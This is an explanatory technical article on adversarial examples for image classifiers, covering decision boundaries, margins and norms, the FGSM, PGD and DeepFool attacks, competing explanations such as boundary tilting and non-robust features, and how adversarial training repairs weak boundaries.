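# Using adversarial examples to find and repair weak decision boundaries in neural networks

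## Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. A network's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer switches from one class to another. A network can do very well on ordinary test images even when this boundary runs extremely close to many of them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that it crosses the boundary. For example, the network may label an altered picture of a cat "dog", although people still see a cat. Since 2013 researchers have used adversarial examples both to find where boundaries run too close to the data and as extra training data to move those boundaries.

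### From input to answer

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives a list of 3,072. Layers of arithmetic turn this list, $x$, into another list, $h(x)$, whose entries are the network's internal features. The last layer then computes one score (a "logit") for each class. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write the score of class $k$ as

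$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where training has fixed the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. The class with the highest score is the answer. A further function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but it leaves their order alone.

The decision boundary between classes $s$ and $t$ is the set of inputs where $f_s(x) = f_t(x)$ and no third class scores higher. In feature space, the space of the vectors $h(x)$, this boundary is flat because the last layer only takes weighted sums. In input space, it can bend and fold in whatever way $h$ does. An attacker changes pixels rather than features, and nobody can write down an explicit formula for the boundary in pixel space.

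### Margin and distance

Two quantities describe how near an input is to the boundary, and people often mix them up. The logit margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

The score margin at an input $x$ is positive when the network classifies $x$ correctly, negative when it misclassifies $x$, and zero on the decision boundary. It can be computed by running the network once. The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to $x$ that moves it onto the boundary, and computing this exactly is infeasible for deep networks. An attack that finds a point across the boundary gives only an upper bound on the distance, since a closer point may exist.

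A small margin need not mean a small distance, because the distance also depends on how steeply the scores change. Take one image with a margin of 2 and another with a margin of 4. If the gap between the top two scores closes by 1 per unit of movement near the first image and by 8 per unit near the second, the boundary is 2 units from the first and only half a unit from the second. Or multiply all the scores by ten: every margin grows tenfold and the boundary stays exactly where it was. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, give the usual approximation, which divides the score gap by its slope:

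$$d(x) \approx \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x f_y(x) - \nabla_x f_k(x) \rVert_q}$$

Here $k$ is the rival class, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input number. The subscript $q$ depends on the distance measure, as the linear example below shows.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the logit margin can stand in for distance to the decision boundary. They estimated the distance for 10,000 test images on existing networks trained to resist attacks, then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by margin. The rankings agreed well for most networks, with correlations of up to 0.86. The two exceptions were trained with methods that directly increase the distance, one of them the method from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). The margin is therefore a convenient substitute for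 distance, but it can fail for networks trained this way.

### Norms, budgets and a linear example

A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change $\delta$. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change in a stated norm. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one for small photographs, all the colour values can change at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

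The choice of norm matters a great deal when there are many inputs. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and outputs "cat" when the weighted sum plus a constant is above zero. For some image, this score is 0.5. Lowering one input by 0.05 reduces the score by only 0.005, but lowering all 100 reduces it by 0.5 and puts the image on the boundary. The boundary is therefore 0.05 away in L∞. In L2, the same change has length $\sqrt{100 \times 0.05^2} = 0.5$, which is the shortest distance to the boundary.

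The slope formula gives the same answers. For an L2 distance, it divides by the L2 norm of the weights, which is 1 here. For an L∞ distance, it divides by the sum of their absolute values, which is 10 here, because an attacker who can change every input can make use of every weight.

As the number of inputs grows, a smaller change to each one is enough to cross the boundary. For 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01, the L2 distance is still 0.5, but the L∞ distance drops to 0.005. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general result that changing each of $n$ inputs by ε can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights.

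The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. If the hundred changes of 0.05 had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.05, a tenth of the shift needed to cross the boundary. This is why a network can classify correctly despite visible noise and still fail under a change too small to notice.

Real networks are not linear, so the linear example has limits. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) show that a network's scores change slope more often along an attack direction than along a random one. Many small input changes can still add up to a large change in a score, but whether linearity fully explains adversarial examples is disputed.

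### How the standard attacks developed

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first attacks on linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently began using gradients to construct attacks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make an image network give a chosen wrong answer while keeping all pixel values in their valid range, and they found a very small one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the network still classified half of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 on the same scale reduced its accuracy to zero.

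The other group worked on malware hidden in PDF files. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, reposted in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues fixed the largest permitted change in advance and pushed the "malicious" score as low as possible within it. They reasoned that a sensible attacker would go well past the boundary, because a slight shift in the decision threshold can stop a file that only just crosses it.

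Both searches were slow. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the attack to one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss, which training minimizes; it rises as the probability of the correct class $y$ falls. The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each input number increases the loss, and the attack moves every number by the full ε in that direction. This is the best possible attack on the linear classifier above, where ε = 0.06 takes the score from 0.5 to −0.1. On a deep network it only approximates the best attack, but the approximation is often good enough. With ε = 0.25, the FGSM caused one handwritten-digit network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

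Where the scores curve, the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to what lies a little further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and clipping the result back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points and made this procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard one:

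$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π maps each updated point to the nearest point within the budget. For L∞, that means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

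### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack within a particular budget, so the figure means little unless both are stated. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Within an L∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Stronger attacks found more errors in the same network, and a still stronger one might find others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper bound on the share of images that no attack within the budget could make the network misclassify.

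To make results comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In the *VanillaBench* comparison (July 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the same budget, well above 45.8%. For about 18 in every 100 test images, the network still classifies the original correctly but gets a slightly altered version wrong.

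### Adversarial, borderline and ambiguous inputs

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, strictly define an adversarial example as an image that a network classifies correctly before a change no larger than ε and incorrectly afterward. In their illustration, a standard network classifies a photograph of bananas as "African crocodile" after each pixel is changed by at most 1% of the range.

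*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that an adversarial example is defined by the mistake it causes, which presupposes a correct answer. The change to the image does not have to be invisible. Researchers normally take the label that people gave the original image as the correct answer and assume that a small change leaves it valid. Attacks can also produce images that do not meet this definition. Kurakin and colleagues call all their altered images "adversarial" but note that the network still classifies some of them correctly.

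A borderline point is something else, a constructed input at which the two highest scores are equal to within a small tolerance. The method in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) produces such points by taking altered images on both sides of a boundary and closing in on it by repeated halving. Another way is to slide along the straight line between two training images of different classes until the answer changes. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does this for a two-class network and applies the name "adversarial example" to any point where the output is close to 0.5. The usage is unfortunate. A line from a cat to a dog has to cross the boundary somewhere even if the classifier is perfect, so the crossing alone is no evidence of a fault. It becomes evidence when the point is still plainly a cat. (Real training images that lie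 close to the boundary on the correct side are different again; these are boundary samples, and nobody has altered them.)

Ambiguous inputs are those on which people, as well as networks, hesitate or disagree, such as the drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck. Wichmann and Geirhos insist on distinguishing them from adversarial examples. The distinction matters because such a picture may belong near a network's decision boundary. Ambiguous inputs are also common in collections meant to expose errors. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports on 10,668 image-label pairs from a challenge to find pictures that fool classifiers. For 38.5% of the pairs, fewer than two thirds of the human raters agreed on whether the label fitted.

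Even with a small perturbation budget, an attack can spoil an image so that people misclassify it too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people classified the altered images that fooled the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, and they got many of them wrong. Robust accuracy therefore counts some answers as errors when the attack has spoiled the image. This matters most for the best networks, because they no longer make the easy mistakes and spoiled images can account for more of their remaining errors.

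### Finding a weakness and repairing it

Szegedy and colleagues said their examples exposed "blind spots" and soon suggested that training on them might help. The idea, now called adversarial training, rests on two assumptions that need separate tests.

Using adversarial examples to repair a network assumes that they locate real weaknesses. An altered image might show that a boundary is in the wrong place, or that the network relies on patterns that people ignore. Or it might only show that, with thousands of input dimensions, any boundary lies close to nearly every point, in which case a single crossing point gives little information about what to fix.

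The other assumption is that training on adversarial examples fixes the underlying weakness, not just the network's errors on those examples. Early results left this unclear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces, and had no resistance to PGD. NIST describes a similar pattern over a longer period, in which researchers publish defences after testing them on weak attacks, and others then break them with stronger ones. Do adversarial examples show where a boundary is at fault? And does training on them move the boundary away from the data, or only away from the points that one attack found?

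## What an adversarial example reveals: the rival explanations and their tests

The right repair for an adversarial example depends on what caused the error. If the boundary is misplaced, better training might move it and leave the rest of what the network has learned intact. But if the network relies on patterns that genuinely predict the class and that a tiny change can reverse, moving the boundary means giving up those patterns. Researchers have proposed explanations since 2013 and tested some of them in experiments.

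### Scattered pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered the oldest and vaguest explanation. They suggested that the misclassified inputs form regions so small that a test set almost never hits one, yet so widely scattered that one lies near every image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. A number drawn at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier does perfectly on any random test, even though every number it gets right has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

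Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Repair would also be unlikely to work, because training on the pockets that an attack finds would leave all the others in place.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also disputed the linear explanation, in which many small input changes add up to a large change in the score. They pointed out that the score itself normally grows with the number of inputs, so the change need not grow relative to it. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and attacked a linear classifier at both sizes. The changes needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits were equally noticeable at both. They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The right half of each image is black in one class and white in the other, and the left half is noise. Moving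 any image to the decision boundary turns its right half visibly grey.

Their own explanation starts with the observation that natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, most of which looks like static. Researchers picture natural images as lying on or near a thin sheet, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A good boundary has to cut this sheet between the classes. Where the boundary goes outside the sheet doesn't affect test accuracy, and it may run almost parallel to the data.

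Suppose cats lie around −1 and dogs around +1 on a horizontal axis, and the images barely vary in the vertical direction. A vertical boundary through zero is 1 unit from the typical cat. Tilt it until it is only 9 degrees from the horizontal, and it still passes between the cats and the dogs, but the typical cat is now 0.16 units away. For normally distributed data centred on zero, Tanay and Griffin calculated the share of inputs whose classification changes when the tilt from the vertical goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$:

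$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

Here $v_z$ is the variance in the vertical direction and $v_\perp$ is the variance in the horizontal direction. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v_\perp$, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers, which would be hard to detect with a test set.

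Overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set, can tilt a boundary this far. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white task with pure noise, then trained a linear classifier with and without regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. With the penalty, the boundary tilted about 3 degrees from the boundary halfway between the average images of the two classes. Without it, the boundary tilted 87 degrees to fit every noise image, and barely visible changes then fooled the classifier.

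On the 3s and 7s, a moderate tilt away from the halfway boundary reduced the test error. Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial examples that come with this tilt type 1. Further tilting only fitted the training set more closely, and they call the resulting examples type 2. Regularisation can remove type 2 examples without reducing accuracy, but removing type 1 examples loses some of the accuracy gained by tilting.

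They proved their results for flat boundaries and only hypothesised that a curved equivalent of type 2 affects deep networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, stress this limit. They computed points on the decision boundary of a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes. If the boundary were flat, the two classes would stay tied along a straight line between any two of these points, but the scores moved well away from a tie. A curved boundary like this has no single angle to measure or correct.

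Regularisation may not prevent tilting in deep networks either. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training to equalise the variance in different directions, a common preprocessing step, regularisation no longer prevented extreme tilting. The classifier misclassified only 1.5% of ordinary test digits, yet changes of the order of $10^{-18}$ fooled it. A regularisation penalty protects against small pixel changes only if it acts in a space that reflects pixel distance, and a deep network's feature space generally does not. Adversarial training might work instead. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes tilting along directions of low variance, which would explain why adversarial examples for networks trained this way lie closer to the image manifold.

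### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that a deep network's decision boundary forms in two stages. Early in training, the boundary moves toward the images until it lies close to the whole manifold the images lie on. Later training bends it into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the cat images and just above the dog images. In a simulation with all the data on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, the trained boundary took this shape instead of forming a wall between the classes.

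The shortest way across such a boundary is perpendicular to the manifold. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and look like noise instead of like the new class. Shamir and colleagues split the changes made by PGD, the standard iterative attack, into parts along and perpendicular to the manifold. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part came close to changing the answer by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the scores but made visual sense, for instance by opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

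The evidence for the two phases of training is weaker. Nobody can view a boundary in thousands of dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training began. They also had to approximate the manifold with a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They leave open why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools a separately trained one.

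Each of these geometric accounts may be right about some examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, point out that an altered image off the manifold may be far from the images of the wrong class, in a pocket beside them, or close to both those images and the decision boundary.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

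$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst change $\delta$ within the budget for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. If $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.5 and the attacker can lower it by 0.7 on every image, the average drops to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training only rewards prediction, so it does not favor a cat's ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. Separately trained networks would tend to learn the same patterns, which would explain transfer.

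To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and slightly altered each image in its training set until the network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every label in the new set looks wrong, because an altered cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat. They trained a new network on these pairs alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

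On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the fresh network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harsher version, all images from the same class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on what was visible in the pictures would then have been misled and scored close to zero on the test, but the fresh network scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the fresh network scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the harsher version, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the original data.

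### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Other researchers soon looked for other ways the fresh network could have learned the correct classes. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images contained faint traces of visible, robust features of the new class. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly relabelled set, so such traces may account for part of the fresh network's 63.3%. The same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the consistently relabelled set. The fresh network's 43.7% after training on that set is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features, even though it is the lower figure.

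Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations are not needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered images scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels can carry information from one network to the next. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed but argued that the information carried over is the first network's features. If those features were useless for real images, the new network would do badly on real images.

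Shamir and colleagues later offered a geometric explanation. The attack pushes each cat image through the boundary to just below the sheet, where its new label is "dog". A new network trained on these images places its boundary slightly above them. The original cat images are higher still, so the network classifies them as cats.

In a reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) changed the attack so that each altered image had to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classified it correctly. Ordinary PGD examples fooled a newly trained network into the same wrong class 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the new examples. Nakkiran then repeated the consistent relabelling with the new examples. A network trained on them learned from the visible content of the images and mostly gave the shifted labels, so it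 scored 2.5% on the correct labels, against 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary PGD examples.

This result is evidence against the idea that a new network can learn the correct classes from any wrong answers a trained network gives. The geometric reading also has trouble explaining it, because Nakkiran's examples cross the first network's boundary too. The dimpled-manifold model would have to add that networks share only some of the directions in which a small change crosses the boundary.

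Nakkiran also constructed a case in which overfitting alone causes the vulnerability. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple boundary withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, although the same network was robust after a single pass through the training data. The result closely resembles the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin produced with noise images, but in a deep network.

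Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can be "bugs" of this sort, peculiar to one trained network. But they claim that removing the bugs will not be enough as long as networks also rely on non-robust features.

Researchers still dispute how real non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found these features of little use in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of images. They regard the features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

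### Separating fragile features from bugs

If both causes exist, it matters how often each is at work. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned Nakkiran's observation into a measurement. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights and averaged the probabilities that these four assigned to each class. Their score compares the averages $\bar f$ for an image $x$ and its altered version $x_{\text{adv}}$:

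$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between unaltered images of the two classes}}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. A score near 1 means the other networks also respond to the altered image as if it came from another class, which suggests that the attack manipulated features they share with the attacked network. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change, so the fault is specific to the attacked network.

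Crawford and colleagues checked this reading by applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to both kinds of adversarial example. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct answer. They also repeated the consistent relabelling experiment, in which the fresh network reached 33.4% accuracy with ordinary examples and 7.8% with Nakkiran's.

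They then ran PGD with 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10 and so look like bugs, with the network's robust accuracy in brackets. A dash means they give no figures for that budget.

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 64.3% (66.5%) | 39.6% (3.7%) | 14.5% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.7%) | – | – |
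| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | – | – | 42.8% (78.8%) | 36.6% (61.6%) | 24.5% (14.2%) | 3.5% (1.4%) |
| SVHN, standard | – | 34.7% (47.7%) | 21.5% (17.5%) | 10.3% (4.0%) | 1.2% (0.7%) | – |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | – | – | 14.2% (82.1%) | 9.4% (63.2%) | 7.0% (15.9%) | 1.3% (1.3%) |

In all four networks, bugs matter most when the perturbation budget is small. Once the budget is large enough to manipulate shared features, PGD almost always manipulates them.

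At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, bugs account for 0.2% of the successful examples against the standard network and 36.6% of those against the adversarially trained one. The table shows which weakness PGD used, and the fragile features were the easier target in the standard network, so the higher share does not mean that adversarial training creates bugs. Accuracy is a better measure of the benefit of adversarial training. A budget of 1/255 cut the standard network's accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%, mostly through bugs, whereas a budget of 5/255 cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.8% to 78.8%.

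Adversarial training also made the shared features harder to manipulate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel needed to manipulate them rose from 0.013 to 0.051 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.021 to 0.045 on SVHN.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) had a narrower effect, evidently repairing bugs but leaving fragile features as they were. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. With SAM, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and from 34.7% to 0.2% at 3/255 on SVHN. Robust accuracy under these small budgets rose by 12.6 and 16.3 percentage points, respectively. But the change needed to manipulate shared features did not increase on either dataset, and the CIFAR-10 network still failed almost completely at 8/255.

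The score depends on the assumption that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. If the attacked network alone had learned a useful pattern, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between bugs and features, and warn that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets. They tested convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on two datasets of small images.

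### What follows for repair

When the fault is a bug, the boundary can be moved with little or no loss of accuracy. In Nakkiran's black-and-white task, the network had a robust boundary after one pass through the data but lost it by fitting wrong labels, so stopping training early was enough to keep it. Regularisation was enough to fix the boundary for Tanay and Griffin's type 2 examples.

Fragile features are harder to deal with because they help on ordinary images. Deleting them from the training data does not ensure that the network will rely on different features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. More than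 90% of the successful attacks at that budget scored above 0.10. Crawford and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had rebuilt fragile features from the filtered images, whereas Li and colleagues had taken similar shortfalls as a sign that robust features alone may not be enough.

Giving up a predictive feature can lower clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues derived this for two classes with overlapping normal distributions, where a classifier trained against attacks relies less on fragile directions than the data alone would justify and loses some accuracy as a result. Accuracy doesn't always fall, though. They also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

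A loss of accuracy does not show which explanation is right, however, because Shamir and colleagues also expect one. They hold that adversarial training leaves the boundary broadly similar and only deepens its dimples. A boundary with deeper dimples has to bend more sharply and may miss small groups of images. Deeper dimples could also explain why larger changes are needed to manipulate shared features.

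Someone repairing a network can start by testing its adversarial examples on several others trained in the same way. If the others classify them correctly, training the network to be smoother may be enough. If they fail too, the rest of the training data probably supports the mistake, and a few corrected examples are unlikely to outweigh that data.

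## Measuring the boundaries of trained image classifiers

The tilting and fragile-feature explanations differ on where a network's boundary runs. Under the first, the boundary can come close to the data along directions that carry little information about the class. Under the second, it comes close along directions that do help to tell the classes apart. An attack can test these explanations by probing the boundary. PGD is poorly suited to this because it raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed budget, so its result mostly shows whether the budget was large enough. Measuring the distance to the boundary requires an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

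### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built such an attack from a calculation that is exact for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose sign gives the answer. The shortest route to the boundary runs straight along the weights:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

The length of this step is the size of the score divided by its slope. In a deep network the slope varies with the input, so DeepFool uses the gradient at the current point. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, recomputes the score and gradient at the new point, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

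Suppose a classifier has one input, $x$, and the score $x^2 - 1$, and the search starts at $x = 3$. The boundary is at 1, so the true distance is 2. The starting score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the first step is 8/6, or about 1.33, and moves the point to 1.67. The next two steps move it to 1.13 and 1.008. The steps keep shrinking, and the point approaches the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues often saw this in practice, so they multiply the total change by 1.02. Here that moves the point to about 0.96, just past the boundary.

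With more than two classes, DeepFool has to choose a rival at every step. Write $c$ for the original class and $x_i$ for the current point. For each rival $k$, the attack computes the gap between the scores and the difference between their gradients:

$$g_k = f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i), \qquad v_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)$$

It then picks the rival $l$ with the smallest value of $|g_k| / \lVert v_k \rVert_2$, which is the distance to that rival's linearised boundary, and moves by

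$$r_i = \frac{|g_l|}{\lVert v_l \rVert_2^2}\, v_l$$

DeepFool moves the input towards the class with the nearest linearised boundary, which need not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1 and "bird" by 2, and moving the input one unit towards each boundary closes the gap to "dog" by 1 and the gap to "bird" by 4. The linearised boundary with "dog" is then 1 unit away and the one with "bird" is half a unit away, so DeepFool moves the input towards "bird".

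DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the changes it found averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length, whereas FGSM needed changes of 4.7% to fool the network on nine images in ten. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 2.3% and 12%. The search used by Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% on the same network, but it took over 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool.

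A loose measurement can also be misleading about whether a repair worked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained this CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Measurements with DeepFool showed that the network had become less robust after the first pass. Measurements with FGSM did not show this loss and exaggerated the later gains.

### Flip points and upper bounds

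DeepFool takes the step that looks shortest at each iteration, so it may miss a closer part of the boundary. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the true distance. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such upper bounds with the lower bounds from certified methods, which prove that no smaller change can alter the classifier's answer.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried to tighten the upper bound by searching for the closest point on the boundary itself, which they call the closest flip point. For an image $x$ in class $s$ and a rival class $t$, they solve

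$$\min_z \lVert z - x \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_s(z) = f_t(z) \ge f_k(z) \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

Because the boundary curves, several points on it may each be closer to the image than their neighbours are, and a search can return one that isn't the closest overall. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary therefore compared algorithms from three software packages with one of their own. The algorithms almost always agreed, and some found a closer point than the others for fewer than 5% of the images. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the points are the closest ones. Their ship-and-plane network was also small and took in 200 numbers per image instead of all the pixels.

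The usual shortcut estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the score gap by its slope once. Checked against the flip points, it gave about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary. For images farther away, the estimate was too low, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. The worked example above shows a milder form of this error, with a first step of 1.33 and a true distance of 2. The direction of the step was much more accurate than its length. Following that direction until the classifier's answer changed led to a crossing that was, on average, only 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, though, the path reached the limits of valid pixel values before it reached a boundary.

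Distances varied widely within this dataset. One image was 0.178 from its closest flip point and another was 2.14 away, twelve times as far. An attack that minimised the loss for the wrong class within an L2 budget of 0.5 produced an adversarial version of the first image 0.494 away, and it could not have succeeded on the second. Robust accuracy at that budget would count one failure and one success, as it would if the two distances were 0.49 and 0.51. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can therefore have very different boundaries.

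The distance between natural images and the decision boundary also changes during training. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked this change. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the boundary kept moving closer to the images during ordinary training, and adversarial training seemed able to prevent this. This finding and the early fall in distance that Shamir and colleagues measured are both consistent with training moving the boundary close to the data.

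### Differences between classes

Song, Wang and Li (2019), in *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked whether some classes are weaker than others. They took 1,500 CIFAR-10 training images and moved each one in 1,000 random directions, in small steps, until the network's prediction changed or the search reached its limit. Although every class has 5,000 training images, 44.61% of the searches ended in "bird" and 25.62% in "frog", but only 0.02% in "horse". On handwritten digits, 79% of the searches found no boundary, 5.31% ended in the digit 3 and 0.02% ended in the digit 0.

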